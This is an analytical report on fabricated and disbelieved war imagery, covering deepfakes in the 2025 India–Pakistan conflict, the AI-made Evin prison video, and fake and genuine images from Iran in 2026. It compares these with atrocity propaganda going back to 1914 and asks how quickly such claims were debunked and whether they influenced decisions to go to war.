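| Karachi port on fire | Plane crash in Philadelphia, January 2025 | 2.9 million | Within 40 minutes |
| Pakistani government montage | Partly a video game | 2.4 million | After more than 20 hours |
| Karachi port "in ashes" | Invented claim | 2 million | None |
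| Pakistani spokesman admits losses | Deepfake | 824,800 | None |
| Trump threatens Pakistan | Deepfake | 793,300 | Within 24 hours |
| Crashed Indian Rafale jet | A different type of jet, which crashed in 2024 | 611,300 | Within 10 minutes, but gone by 27 May |

Two posts reported the same attack on Karachi, which never happened. The one with a traceable video got a note within 40 minutes, but the one without video never got one, perhaps because it is easier to prove where a video came from than that nothing happened at a port. Many users asked Grok, X's chatbot, whether claims were true, but ISD found that Grok could not keep up and verified some claims only days later.

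The Digital Rights Foundation published the third study, *Conflict in the Age of Algorithms*, in August 2026. Khan, Khan and colleagues recorded about 1,100 posts from May to December 2025, including 275 on X. They counted hate speech as well as false claims, and their Indian data came from CSOH, so the study is not an independent check on the earlier report. They did not report what share of posts carried warnings. They found that every post they had documented on X from April and May 2025 was still online more than a year later, whereas TikTok had removed most of the videos and Meta had removed a good part of the material on Facebook and Instagram.

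### Whether any official decision rested on a fake

None of the three studies identifies an official decision in either country that depended on a fake. The main decisions followed real events. India struck after the killings at Pahalgam, and Pakistan's National Security Committee authorised its armed forces to respond after India's strikes. Pakistan launched its largest retaliation on 10 May, hours before the ceasefire, after both countries had exchanged drones and missiles for days. The minutes of these discussions are secret, so a fake could still have influenced somebody in private.

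The CSOH report states that online disinformation "fed into real-world escalation". However, CSOH collected posts, which are evidence of what people could see but not of why ministers acted. The Digital Rights Foundation writes that disinformation brought two nuclear-armed states "to the edge of miscalculation", but also states that it did not measure the effect on public opinion. One of its examples is the rumour of a radiation leak at Kirana Hills in Pakistan. CSOH detected a coordinated campaign about such a leak on the night of 12 May, two days after the ceasefire. The campaign might have endangered the ceasefire, but it came too late to have driven the fighting.

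Officials helped to spread fakes, as Rijiju and the Pakistani government account did. But sharing a false claim of victory doesn't mean they relied on it, and military commanders had better information than the public about many of these claims. Pakistan's leaders knew that Karachi's port had not been destroyed and that their spokesman had admitted nothing, and India's air force had its own records of the air battle.

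Claims about what the other side had just done, or was about to do, were harder to check. At a real news conference on 8 May, Chaudhry denied Indian media reports that Pakistan had fired missiles at 15 places in India, and said any Pakistani response would be "visible, loud, and undeniable". A leader who wrongly believed such a report could have ordered a counterstrike within hours. Fakes of this sort would be much more dangerous than a video of a burning port when leaders have little time to decide. They are one reason for proposals to let rival governments check viral claims with each other directly.

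### False victories and false atrocities

Most of the famous fakes of May 2025 showed the viewer's own side winning, rather than atrocities. Such fakes may make it easier for leaders to stop fighting, because people who think their side has already won have less reason to demand another strike. The Digital Rights Foundation found that users on Pakistani social media celebrated the conflict as an overwhelming victory. Many Indians had heard on television that India had won. Both governments could accept a ceasefire without telling their supporters that they had lost.

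The online abuse of India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, counts against this argument. After the ceasefire, nationalists attacked him and his daughter so fiercely that he locked his X account. Khan attributes the abuse to people who had believed the stories of Indian dominance and could not understand why the fighting had stopped. A ceasefire that may be welcome to people who think India has punished the terrorists will seem a betrayal to people who think it has taken Islamabad. Audiences can also come to want greater victories. In the Reuters Institute's *Truth is the casualty*, BOOM's editor recalls that official images of the strikes at first satisfied Indian audiences, before the flood of fakes on 7 and 8 May. Still, online abuse is a poor measure of public opinion, and the Indian government kept to the ceasefire despite it.

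A false atrocity puts pressure on leaders to keep fighting, because stopping would seem to leave the victims unavenged. Some fakes from the conflict were of this kind. Several Indian channels reported that Pakistani terrorists had carried out a suicide bombing in Rajouri, in Indian-administered Kashmir, but the authorities never confirmed it. Pakistani accounts blamed a fire at Islamabad's Faisal Mosque on an Indian drone strike. After the ceasefire, a deepfake showed Trump accusing India of breaking it with a drone attack on civilians. The video had more than 344,000 views on Facebook, according to Full Fact's *Video of Donald Trump talking about India and Pakistan is a deepfake*, far fewer than the most popular fake victories had on X. None of the three studies counts fake victories and atrocities separately, so it is unclear which kind was more common.

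The same fake can also look like a victory in one country and an atrocity in the other. Indians shared the image of the ruined stadium in triumph, but a Pakistani who believed it would have seen an attack on a civilian building. This matters more now than in 1917, when few Germans could read the *Daily Mail*, because people in both countries can now see the same image online.

On 7 May, Pakistani shelling killed twelve civilians, including Qari Mohammad Iqbal, who taught at a religious school in Poonch. Several Indian channels called him a terrorist whom Indian forces had killed, and one used a photograph from a colleague's condolence message. Their reports hid a civilian death that India could truthfully have held against Pakistan. The local police promptly denied the story. On 28 June a judge ordered a criminal investigation of News18 and Zee News, and wrote that the channels' apologies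 did not remove the duty to investigate.

### Deepfakes and border incidents since the ceasefire

People kept making deepfakes after the fighting. In *How AI-Driven Deepfakes Are Fueling Disinformation Against India On X*, BOOM investigators Rebelo, Alphonso and Chowdhury (2025) described a coordinated campaign against India's military and political leaders. For example, hours after an Indian fighter crashed at the Dubai Air Show in November 2025, a fake video showed Singh criticising the government for buying Indian-made jets.

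In July 2026, Indian intelligence agencies warned of fabricated videos of soldiers making political remarks during nationwide protests over a leaked exam paper. *Deepfake Threat* (2026) reports that the agencies had found about 20 such posts and suspected Pakistan's intelligence service, but their suspicion doesn't prove who made the videos. In September, *AI-Altered Videos of Pakistan’s Defence Minister Being Shared as Real* (Anika K, 2026) showed that two videos of the minister, Khawaja Asif, had been altered.

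There has also been real shooting. Kashmir Life's *Jammu Kashmir* reported an exchange of small-arms fire in Rajouri district late on a Friday night in July 2026, after Indian troops saw suspicious movement. According to Kunitsyna (2026), the Indian channel NDTV called it the first major violation of the ceasefire since May 2025, and its sources said the troops had stopped terrorists from crossing. IANS's *Army opens fire after suspicious movement along LoC in J&K's Poonch* (2026) reported that Indian soldiers in Poonch opened fire on 16 November after suspicious movement there. None of these reports links the shooting to a fake.

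## Fake and disbelieved evidence in the Iran wars of 2025 and 2026

Israel began a twelve-day war with Iran on 13 June 2025, a month after India and Pakistan stopped fighting. During the war, leading news organisations mistook an AI-made video of a real air strike for genuine footage. The United States and Israel attacked Iran together on 28 February 2026, and during the war that followed, people dismissed a genuine photograph of children's graves as a fake.

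### The video of the gate at Evin prison

On 23 June 2025, the day before the ceasefire, Israel bombed Evin prison in Tehran, where Iran holds political prisoners. The Israeli military confirmed the strike the same day. Iranian authorities said 80 people died. Human rights groups and other observers reported deaths among prisoners, local residents and commuters (Alimardani and Gregory, *Iran-Israel AI War Propaganda Is a Warning to the World*, 2025). A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that Israel had committed a war crime by deliberately attacking a civilian object (Center for Human Rights in Iran, *UN Fact-Finding Mission Warns Iran’s Human Rights Crisis Could Worsen*, 2026).

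The fake was a six-second black-and-white clip, made to look like security camera footage, of an explosion destroying the prison's gate. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, traced it to a network of false accounts on X, which the group named PRISONBREAK. *We Say You Want a Revolution* (Fittarelli, Scott and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs what the accounts posted that day, using strike times from Human Rights Watch.

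| Tehran time, 23 June | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:17 | Earliest time for the first strike |
| 11:52 | A PRISONBREAK account first mentions an explosion at Evin |
| 12:05 | Another PRISONBREAK account posts the video of the gate |
| 12:06 | The first apparently genuine video of the aftermath appears on X |
| 12:09 | A separate account, probably working with the network, posts an AI-made video of the prison burning |
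| 12:18 | Latest time for the last strike |
| 12:36 | The network starts urging people in Tehran to go to the prison and free the inmates |
| About 13:05 | Israel's foreign minister, Gideon Sa'ar, posts the video of the gate |

The network had little reach of its own. One of its calls to free the prisoners got 46,000 views, but the others got almost no response from real users. The video of the gate spread because more prominent people and organisations picked it up. Sa'ar shared it with the words "Viva la libertad, carajo!" (long live freedom, damn it), and the BBC, Sky News, *The New York Times* and the German broadcaster ARD all used or referred to the footage. As with the Vukovar report in 1991, several respected organisations relied on one unverified source.

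The first credible doubt came a day later, on 24 June, when the forensics specialist Hany Farid wrote that somebody had probably animated an old photograph with AI. He was cautious because heavy compression made the clip hard to analyse. On 27 June the German broadcaster DW published a fuller refutation, *Viral Evin prison blast video is likely AI fake* (2025). It matched the clip to a photograph of the gate that had been online since 2023, down to the missing tiles. The shrubs in the clip were bare, although it was June and pictures of the real damage showed them in leaf. Alimardani and Gregory trace the still images to an article from 2021, but by either account the picture was at least two years old. By 27 June, *The New York Times*, the BBC and ARD had removed the footage and added notes to their reports.

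The debunking lag was therefore about four days. Citizen Lab did not describe the network behind the video until 2 October, more than three months after the strike.

The video is almost the reverse of fabricated atrocity evidence. The strike was real and killed many people, but the video made it look like a clean, precise attack on a symbol of repression. It can't have helped to start the war, which was already ten days old, and the ceasefire took hold the next day. The network seems to have wanted an uprising but failed to start one. Iranian security forces took control of the prison that afternoon and moved the prisoners elsewhere. Debunking the video earlier would mainly have made it harder to present the attack as harmless to civilians.

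The calls to go to the prison could have done more harm than the video. Within minutes of the last strike, the accounts told people that the area was safe. Unless the operators knew Israel's plans, they were sending people towards a target that Israel might bomb again.

### Who ran the network

There is strong evidence that the accounts belonged to a professional team. Fittarelli and colleagues found more than 50 of them, many with stolen or faceless profile pictures. Nearly all were created in 2023, but they made 99.5 per cent of their posts after January 2025. About half had registered with the same unusual email domain. At least three quarters of the posts came from X's desktop site, and most appeared during working hours in the Middle East.

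Citizen Lab said it could not attribute the network conclusively, partly because X does not give researchers the account data they would need. It compared three explanations and judged it most likely that an Israeli government agency, or a contractor under its close supervision, ran the network. It gave a US agency a medium-high likelihood and any other government a low one.

The main argument for Israeli involvement is timing. The accounts posted a video of the strike while the bombs were still falling, which suggests that somebody had prepared it in advance. But the clip appeared up to 48 minutes after the first strike, and turning an old photograph into six seconds of video doesn't necessarily take that long. Citizen Lab concedes that a professional group could conceivably have made it without advance notice. A second, longer video is harder to explain this way. It combined AI-made images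 with apparently real footage of guards abusing prisoners, was professionally edited, and appeared within an hour of the last strike.

The network's posts had also matched the timing of the Israeli campaign before the Evin strike. On 13 June, as the first bombs fell, it published at least nine posts with pictures or videos of supposed unrest and exploding military vehicles. Two days later it told Iranians to withdraw their money and posted apparently AI-made scenes of queues at cash machines. A pattern over ten days is better evidence of coordination than one well-timed clip, although an outside group that supported Israel could have reacted quickly to the news each time.

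Some of the other evidence does little to identify who was responsible. Skilled use of AI and fluent Persian fit all three explanations equally well. Citizen Lab also counts Sa'ar's post as evidence of Israeli involvement and notes that he never retracted it. But the same clip fooled BBC editors, who were not part of any operation, so it may have fooled Sa'ar too.

### The crackdown before the second war

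The killing of Iranian protesters in January 2026 was real. Protests over the economy began on 28 December 2025 and spread to all 31 provinces. On the evening of 8 January the government cut off the internet and telephones, and the violence escalated soon afterwards, according to the UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission* (2026). Witnesses in Tehran, Karaj and Fardis saw security forces fire rifles and heavy machine guns at crowds. The commander of the police special forces said the police had used no firearms.

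On 11 January, footage emerged of families searching among what appeared to be hundreds of body bags at the Kahrizak morgue, south of Tehran. Eurovision News Spotlight's *Iran crackdown* (2026) verified three more videos from the morgue a few days later. BBC specialists confirmed hundreds of deaths despite the blackout, according to GIJN's *How BBC Experts Confirmed Hundreds Killed in Iran's Protest Crackdown*.

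The death toll is disputed, but even the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, acknowledged that "thousands of people" had died. On 21 January an Iranian state foundation announced 3,117 deaths, including members of the security forces and 690 people it called "rioters". A human rights organisation that the UN mission considers credible, but does not name, estimated more than 7,000, including up to 6,500 protesters and at least 200 members of the security forces. The mission's own findings are preliminary, and it also collected evidence that some protesters burned vehicles and damaged buildings.

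False material circulated beside this evidence:

- Fact-checkers at the news agency AFP found that one video of a supposed Iranian demonstration came from Greece. Another, of a protester tearing down an Iranian flag, came from Nepal.
- An image of people cleaning blood off a street, shared thousands of times, was probably AI-made. Full Fact's *Fake image of people cleaning blood off street in Iran shared online* pointed to its nonsensical shop signs.
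- A picture agency, SalamPix, supplied AI-generated images from Iran, including a protest scene, to news organisations. Baig and Kietzmann (2026), in *How fake images from Iran misled media outlets*, admit that their own employer, DW, was among those it misled.

The SalamPix images are the most worrying of these, because editors use agencies partly to avoid checking every picture on social media themselves.

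Al-Monitor's *AI-created Iran protest videos gain traction* (2026) reported a warning from NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, that foreign users were making AI videos of the protests "to advance their own narratives". Those narratives may have included calls for intervention, but NewsGuard's warning does not link them to any government's decision. PRISONBREAK had spent 2025 calling for Iranians themselves to revolt, which is different from asking another country to bomb Iran.

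It is harder to establish how much the crackdown mattered to the American and Israeli leaders who ordered the 2026 attack. In June 2025 Israel said it aimed to damage Iran's nuclear and missile programmes, though Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu also called on Iranians to stand up to their rulers. President Donald Trump posted in support of regime change on 22 June 2025. After the 2026 attack, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, mocked the "rescue" that Trump had promised. A promise of rescue would fit an argument for war based on the killing of protesters, but a mocking remark by an enemy minister is weak evidence of Trump's reasons for attacking.

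The available evidence neither links synthetic media to the decision to attack nor rules out a link. The UN mission investigated the killings and fact-checkers investigated the posts, but neither examined how leaders in Washington and Jerusalem decided. The fakes circulated for weeks before the first strikes, early enough to have influenced the decision. Exposing all of them in January would still have left the humanitarian argument for intervention almost intact, because anyone making it, sincerely or as a pretext, could have cited the verified footage from Kahrizak and Khamenei's own admission.

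### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, a missile destroyed much of the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. Air strikes on Iran had begun at 9:45. A satellite image from 10:23 shows the school undamaged, and the provincial governor said the missile hit at 10:45. Staff had started calling parents at about 10:00, but many families lived in villages outside the city and could not reach the school in time.

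The school stood beside a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. It had once been inside the compound, but by 2016 it had its own walls and entrances. Amnesty International's *New investigation demands accountability for deadly US strike on school* concluded that US forces had hit the school directly, probably with a Tomahawk cruise missile, which only the United States was using in the war. Amnesty called the strike unlawful and also criticised Iran for putting a school next to a military target.

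Amnesty's evidence about the missile is good but indirect. The Tomahawk in the available footage hit the compound, not the school. Iranian state television displayed what appeared to be Tomahawk fragments, but Amnesty could not independently verify that a similar missile had hit the school. On 11 March, two days after Trump said that "Iran or somebody else" was responsible, *The New York Times* reported that a preliminary US military investigation had attributed the strike on the school to outdated data. That is stronger evidence of American responsibility, because US investigators had no reason to wrongly blame their own forces.

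The number of dead is less certain.

| Source | Figure |
|---|---|
| Araghchi, 2 March 2026 | More than 160 girls |
| News agency of Iran's judiciary, 3 March | At least 110 schoolchildren, 26 teachers and four parents |
| Iranian authorities, 7 March | Pictures of 119 dead children |
| UN fact-finding mission, 10 March | Reportedly more than 165 people |
| Iranian authorities, cited by Amnesty on 16 March | 168 people |
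| Iranian authorities, cited in Amnesty's later version | 156 people |
| Hindustan Times, 20 September | 123 people |

The earlier of the two totals Amnesty cites comes from *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (Amnesty International, 2026). Amnesty could not corroborate either total because it had no access to Iran and the internet was down. The lowest total for all the dead comes from *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* (Hindustan Times, 2026), an article about the Pentagon's investigation. Its headline lists AI among the factors behind the strike.

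The judiciary's agency broke down the "at least 110" children into 66 boys and 54 girls, which adds up to 120, not 110. Even so, that breakdown contradicts Araghchi's claim about more than 160 girls. Boys and girls both attended the school, on separate floors. Araghchi was exaggerating a real atrocity, or repeating somebody else's exaggeration, and people who had reason to distrust his government could cite that as a reason to doubt everything else he posted.

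### The photograph of the graves

On 2 March, Araghchi posted his claim about the girls with an aerial photograph of rows of small, freshly dug graves. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026) reports that some accounts belonging to Iranian opposition supporters abroad immediately called the photograph AI-generated. In India, a spokesperson for the opposition Congress party shared it, and an influencer who supports the ruling BJP replied that it showed Indonesia during the Covid pandemic. His reply had more than 600,000 views when Alt News examined it in *Mass burial of students in Iran*. A day after that reply, he made the same claim about another picture of the site.

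The two objections contradict each other, since a photograph of Indonesia would not be AI-generated. The people who raised them probably also had different motives. The Iranian exiles were rejecting a statement by a government they opposed, while the Indian influencer was seeking an advantage in domestic politics.

Alt News first ran a reverse image search, which led to Araghchi's post and to Reuters, which had published the photograph on 2 March with a caption placing it in Minab. The fact-checkers then found four more photographs of the burial site, posted by Iran's embassy in India. Finally, they compared the site with images on Google Maps and identified it as Minab's cemetery. The map comparison is the most important step because anyone can repeat it, whereas Reuters had credited the picture to Iranian sources and the embassy was not neutral. Alimardani and Rigot also report that later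 verification confirmed that the photograph was authentic.

Identifying the cemetery does not establish how many people died. In *What Happened at the Bombed School in Minab?*, Eikdar (2026) wrote on 5 March that further images of the graves did not appear to be AI-generated but showed far fewer than a hundred. Her doubt about the death toll was reasonable because it rested on what the pictures showed and did not require denying the strike. The pictures may have shown fewer graves than deaths because they did not cover the whole burial site or because some families buried their children elsewhere.

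A fake picture of the burials also circulated. It showed bodies wrapped in white cloth and appeared in a post on X on 3 March, captioned "165 coffins of schoolgirls being buried today". Lead Stories' *Image Of Bodies Wrapped In White Fabric Does NOT Show Mass Funeral* (2026) reported that the account behind the image later disclosed that it had used AI. Full Fact also found that a widely shared image of the burials was AI-generated and did not match the photographs from Iranian state media. Within about a day, people online could see a genuine picture of the graves and a fake picture of the funeral, both attached to a real strike. Someone who had just learned that the funeral picture was AI-made could easily have assumed that the picture of the graves was too.

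### Blackouts and official lies

The fakes and the disbelief both came from a shortage of trustworthy pictures. People knew that Israel had bombed Evin prison and were waiting for footage, so a plausible clip seemed to confirm what they already believed. At Minab, the best early picture came from a government with a long record of lying, and people knew how easily AI could produce such an image, so they had reasons to doubt it. Most viewers could not inspect either place, so they judged the pictures by what they thought of whoever had posted them.

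The Iranian government made this worse by cutting off the internet during both wars and the January crackdown. In March, the blackout made it harder for Iranians to prove a crime against them. Amnesty could not speak directly to witnesses or bereaved families in Minab and relied on three people outside Iran who had contacts there. In January, the blackout hid the government's own crimes, though some information came out through a few illegal satellite connections, outgoing telephone calls and people who had left the country, according to the *IRN Country Bulletin Protests of December 2025 to January 2026*.

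Blackouts also left Iranians misinformed about their own danger. In June 2025 a man in the Sattar Khan district of Tehran told Alimardani and Gregory that Israel had "nothing to do with us". Days earlier, Israeli strikes had killed a 23-year-old poet and her family in the same district. State media were playing down the damage, and Israeli messages stressed the precision of the strikes. HRANA, a US-based human rights organisation, estimated that at least 417 civilians had died by 25 June. Yet until they saw the destruction themselves, some Iranians assumed their government was inventing or inflating the death toll. False emergency alerts made with AI circulated alongside official messages, so people also had to guess whether a warning to leave was real.

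Iranian officials had earned much of this distrust. During the war of June 2025, state television broadcast AI-generated pictures of Israeli jets that Iran had supposedly shot down. Iran International, an opposition outlet, says state television also presented old footage of Russian missiles as Iranian strikes. Witnesses told the UN mission that after the January killings, the authorities pressed families to say that "terrorists" had killed their relatives, or that the dead had belonged to a pro-government militia. Amnesty reported that two months later, officials in Minab withheld children's remains until their families had taken part in a state funeral, and filmed injured survivors in the ruins of the school. The children's deaths were real, but the government used them for propaganda in a way that many Iranians would have recognised.

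Such a record is a good reason to check what a government publishes, but it does not show that any particular picture is false. The people who called the photograph AI-generated did not check. Their mistake is an example of the liar's dividend, an effect researchers have also tested in surveys. In this case, the accused government did not need to call the photograph fake itself. The liar's dividend also harms protesters, because the Iranian government has long dismissed evidence of its own violence as a foreign fabrication, and AI-made protest videos give it real examples of fabrication to cite.

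Experts cannot always determine whether a video is authentic. On 15 June 2025 Iranian state media circulated a video of an Israeli strike on Borhan Street in Tehran. Other evidence confirmed the strike and its civilian victims. Some specialists working with the human rights organisation WITNESS found signs of AI in the video, while Farid and the BBC's verification team found no conclusive evidence of fakery. The video was a recording of a security camera's screen and had no metadata, so its authenticity is still unresolved.

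The United States also withheld information about Minab. On 10 March the White House said that the Pentagon would publish a full report on the school. Four months later, lawmakers were still demanding the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Prompt publication would have rebutted the claim that the graves were fake better than any analysis of the photograph, because nobody could plausibly have accused the Pentagon of inventing an American strike on a school to help Iran.

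## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table below lists thirteen false or unverified claims from wars between 1914 and 2026. A question mark means the date is uncertain. The debunking lag is "open" where nobody has published a refutation that others could check. The photograph of the graves in Minab is not in the table because it was genuine.

| Claim | First claim | Decision for war | Start of fighting | First credible doubt | Authoritative refutation | Lag | Reach | Real crimes alongside | Effect |
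|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severed hands in Belgium | Autumn 1914? | Britain by 4 Aug 1914; US Apr 1917 | Aug 1914 | Mar 1915 | 1928? | 14 years? | Allied and American press | German army killed 6,427 civilians | Too late for Britain; at most a slow effect on the US |
| Corpse factory | Late Feb 1917 | US Apr 1917; China Aug 1917 | Aug 1914 | 11 Mar 1917 | 27 Apr 1917; British admission 2 Dec 1925 | 2 months; 8 years 9 months to the admission | Press in at least 12 countries | Killings and forced labour in Belgium | None shown on any entry into the war |
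| Gleiwitz raid | 31 Aug 1939 | By 25 Aug 1939 | 1 Sept 1939 | ? | Dec 1945 | Over 6 years | German public, foreign reporters | SS murders to stage the attacks | None on the decision |
| 58,000 ethnic Germans dead or missing | 10 Feb 1940 | By 25 Aug 1939 | 1 Sept 1939 | Mar 1943 | 1959 | 19 years | German and foreign press | Poles did kill ethnic Germans, in far smaller numbers | Helped justify the occupation |
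| Kuwaiti incubators | 5 Sept 1990 | Nov 1990?; Congress 12 Jan 1991 | 16 Jan 1991 | 17 Jan 1991 | 15 Mar 1991 | 191 days | 35 to 53 million viewers, the President, senators | Iraqi forces killed hundreds | Possible in the Senate, unproven |
| Children in Vukovar | 20 Nov 1991 | Months earlier | Summer 1991 | 21 Nov 1991 | 21 Nov 1991 | 1 day | Serbian television audience | Killings of Serb civilians; Ovčara | Perhaps more volunteers |
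| Iraqi shredder (unverified) | 12 Mar 2003 | Commons 18 Mar 2003; US earlier? | 20 Mar 2003 | 21 Feb 2004 | None | Open | *Times* readers, senior politicians | Halabja, Anfal | Very unlikely to have decided the vote |
| Libyan air attacks on protesters, and mercenaries | 21 Feb 2011 | 17 Mar 2011 | 19 Mar 2011 | 1 Mar 2011 | Late June 2011 | 4 months | World television, Security Council | Security forces shot protesters | Part of the case for intervention |
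| Mass rape in Libya (unverified) | Late Mar 2011 | 17 Mar 2011 | 19 Mar 2011 | 29 Apr 2011 | None | Open | Security Council, world press | Killings, torture, disappearances | At most helped sustain the campaign |
| Staged scenes in Donbas | 18 Feb 2022 | Before 18 Feb 2022? | 24 Feb 2022 | 18 Feb 2022 | 18 to 23 Feb 2022 | Hours to 5 days | Russian-speaking audiences | Both armies had shelled residential areas | None visible |
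| Deepfake of Pakistan's spokesman | 8 May 2025 | India by 7 May 2025 | 7 May 2025 | 8 May 2025 | 9 May 2025 | 1 day | 1.2 million views for two posts; four Indian outlets | Pahalgam; civilian deaths on both sides | None shown |
| Video of the Evin gate | 23 June 2025 | By 13 June 2025 | 13 June 2025 | 24 June 2025 | 27 June 2025 | 4 days | BBC, *The New York Times*, ARD | The strike itself killed about 80 people | None on the start of the war |
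| Fake images of Iran's crackdown | Jan 2026 | ? | 28 Feb 2026 | Early 2026? | Early 2026? | Weeks at most? | Several news organisations | Security forces killed thousands | Unknown |

Some of these figures depend on what counts as a refutation. The lag for the corpse factory story is two months if the German explanation of the mistranslation counts, and almost nine years if only the British admission does. For the severed hands story, the table counts Ponsonby's 1928 book as the refutation, although people had challenged the story long before.

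### Claims and decisions

Five of the thirteen claims appeared only after the fighting had started. The fakes at Gleiwitz and in Donbas came earlier, but both invaders had almost certainly decided to invade by then. The two stories from the First World War appeared too late to influence Britain's decision to fight. They could have influenced only countries that joined later, and those countries had stronger reasons to fight than the stories.

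The remaining four claims circulated while leaders were, at least officially, still deciding. The shredder story probably made no difference, because the House of Commons vote was so lopsided, and the fake images of Iran's crackdown added little to verified footage of the same killings. The incubator story and the early reports from Libya are harder to dismiss, because both preceded votes whose outcome a few people could have changed.

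The incubator story appeared 129 days before Congress voted, and the refutation came 62 days after the vote. The Libyan reports appeared 24 days before the Security Council voted. The Pentagon's doubts were public 16 days before that vote, but Amnesty's findings came three months after it.

A full refutation clearly came before a state entered a war in only two cases. Germany explained the mistranslation behind the corpse factory story more than three months before China declared war, but nobody has shown that Chinese ministers cared about the story or read the explanation. In 2022 investigators exposed the Donbas videos before Russia invaded, but the Russian government was behind the campaign and already knew its claims were false. Debunking has become faster and wars have still started, but none of these cases shows what would happen if a sound refutation reached leaders who believed a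 story and were still undecided about going to war.

### Real crimes, closed territory and corrections

Most of the false stories were about an army or government that was committing real crimes at the time. Those crimes made the stories believable, and there was still a case against the accused after a story was disproved. Gleiwitz is the clearest exception, since no Polish attack took place there and the SS committed the murders. The Evin video is a different kind of exception, because it made a deadly strike look harmless.

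Closed borders delayed checking in Kuwait, but access was not always necessary or sufficient. Investigators exposed the Donbas videos within days without entering separatist territory, because the files contained the evidence. Coalition forces controlled Abu Ghraib from the spring of 2003, but nobody published a check of the shredder witness's names and dates. In 1917 a reader in London needed only a good dictionary and the *Frankfurter Zeitung*, which had reported that the plant processed horses, though wartime rules made German newspapers hard to get. In several cases the obstacle was that the people with the information kept quiet or did not want to look.

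Corrections usually seem to have reached fewer people than the claims did. The evidence is mostly indirect, because there are no counts of both audiences for the older cases. The 1925 admission that the corpse factory story was false is an exception. Officials in London and Geneva still remembered it more than sixteen years later, and it made them doubt true reports of the Holocaust. A correction that is widely known and long remembered can therefore still do harm if people take it as a reason to disbelieve later reports.

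The lags have shortened from years in the 1930s and 1940s to days in the 2020s, but not steadily. Reuters needed one day in 1991, while the Libyan reports took four months in 2011. The recent figures are also biased toward short lags, because fakes from the past two years can appear in the table only if they were exposed quickly.

### Four different effects

When people say that a false story "led to war", they may mean that it caused the war, won a close vote, recruited allies or made the fighting more brutal. The evidence differs a good deal from one effect to another.

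A story causes a war if leaders would not have fought without it, and no case in the table offers good evidence of that. Libya comes closest, because the legal basis for the air strikes was a threat to civilians. But the most important claim there was a forecast about Benghazi, which was not fabricated and which no one can now test. The evidence against causation is much better. For example, Germany's army had its orders to attack Poland six days before the Gleiwitz raid.

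The incubator story is the strongest candidate for a fabrication that may have swung a close vote, because the Senate's margin was narrow, but nobody has identified a senator whose vote it changed. The Security Council's vote on Libya was even closer, but its members also had solid evidence that Gaddafi's forces were killing people.

Libya provides the best evidence on recruiting allies. Britain and France needed other governments' support, and the doubtful claim about mercenaries appears in both Security Council resolutions. No other case has such a direct link to an official decision, although the claim's inclusion doesn't prove that it persuaded anybody. The Australian senators who reportedly changed their minds in 1991 would be better evidence, but nobody has named them. In 1939 the German stories persuaded neither Britain nor France.

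The evidence on brutality is stronger than the evidence on any other effect. German officers in Belgium in 1914 ordered mass executions because they believed that civilians were shooting at their men. The believers gave the orders themselves, so there is no long chain of voters, ministers and diplomats to reconstruct. Most of those officers were repeating a delusion, not a deliberate lie. The figure of 58,000 dead is the best example among deliberate fabrications, since the German authorities used the supposed mass crimes of the Poles to justify harsher laws against them. The link between the Vukovar report and the killings at Ovčara is much weaker, because the beatings began hours before the broadcast.

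### Political science on leaders who deceive

Political scientists have mostly studied a related subject, how leaders mislead their own public before a war. They disagree about whether democracy discourages such deception, and both sides make their case in *H-Diplo/ISSF Exchange on "Democracy, Deception, and Entry into War"* (McAllister, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2013). Dan Reiter argues that elected leaders avoid deception because open debate, a professional bureaucracy and rival parties make exposure likely, and they expect severe consequences if they are exposed. John Schuessler replies that leaders who need the public's consent have a strong reason to manufacture it, which leaders who can ignore the public do not.

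Schuessler argued in *The Deception Dividend* (2010) that leaders turn to deception when they want a war that will not be easy to win, and then try to shift the blame for the fighting onto the enemy. His *Deceit on the Road to War* (2015) adds "overselling", or exaggerating the stakes. A staged attack like the one at Gleiwitz is an extreme form of blame-shifting, while the incubator story is closer to overselling. Schuessler's own cases are the American entry into the Second World War, Vietnam and Iraq in 2003, and none of them is mainly about an atrocity.

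Much of the argument concerns President Franklin Roosevelt in 1941. In September a German submarine fired on an American destroyer, the *Greer*. The historian David Greenberg recounts in *Roundtable 9-21* (McAllister, Caverley and colleagues, 2017) that Roosevelt called this a clear act of aggression, although the navy had told him the Germans might not have known the ship's nationality. Schuessler and the historian Marc Trachtenberg think Roosevelt was looking for a way into the war. Reiter answers that Roosevelt's naval policy was largely public and that he chose not to inflame opinion over five other naval incidents. That restraint is good evidence that Roosevelt was not constantly looking for pretexts, but it does not make his account of the *Greer* honest.

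In *Why Leaders Lie*, Mearsheimer concludes that leaders lie to their own people more often than to other governments. He found so few lies between states that nearly all fit into one chapter. He also thinks the public forgives a lie if the policy works. Jonathan Caverley, another contributor to the 2017 roundtable, agrees that voters punish failed wars rather than lies. In *Limited Spin*, Maxey (2021) challenges this with survey experiments in which presidents lost support over misinformation even after a successful operation. Mearsheimer did not test his claims systematically, and left out the question of when lies succeed because he could not find a good answer.

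The most relevant study for the timing of corrections is *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas* (Kaufmann, 2004), on the American debate before the Iraq war. Kaufmann finds that President George W. Bush and his senior officials had wanted since early 2001 to remove Saddam Hussein but began their public campaign only in the summer of 2002. They claimed that he could not be deterred, worked with al-Qaeda, was close to having nuclear weapons, and already had chemical and biological weapons. According to Kaufmann, the information needed to refute nearly all of these claims was available before the war, inside and outside the government.

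Kaufmann gives five reasons why correction failed:

- The White House recast Iraq from a regional problem into a direct threat to the United States.
- It controlled the intelligence agencies and published only what suited it.
- The public gives a president more credit on foreign policy than it gives outside critics.
- The press, independent experts and the opposition were too weak to make up for this.
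- The attacks of September 2001 had left people frightened and less sceptical.

Only the fear after the attacks was temporary, so he saw no reason to be confident that the failure would not recur. Krebs and Kaufmann (2005) offer competing explanations in *Selling the Market Short?*. Greenberg points out that many commentators and reporters did argue against the war, and he thinks instead that the debate took place and the wrong side won. If Greenberg is right, an earlier correction would have helped little, because much of the public was ready to connect Iraq with terrorism before the campaign began.

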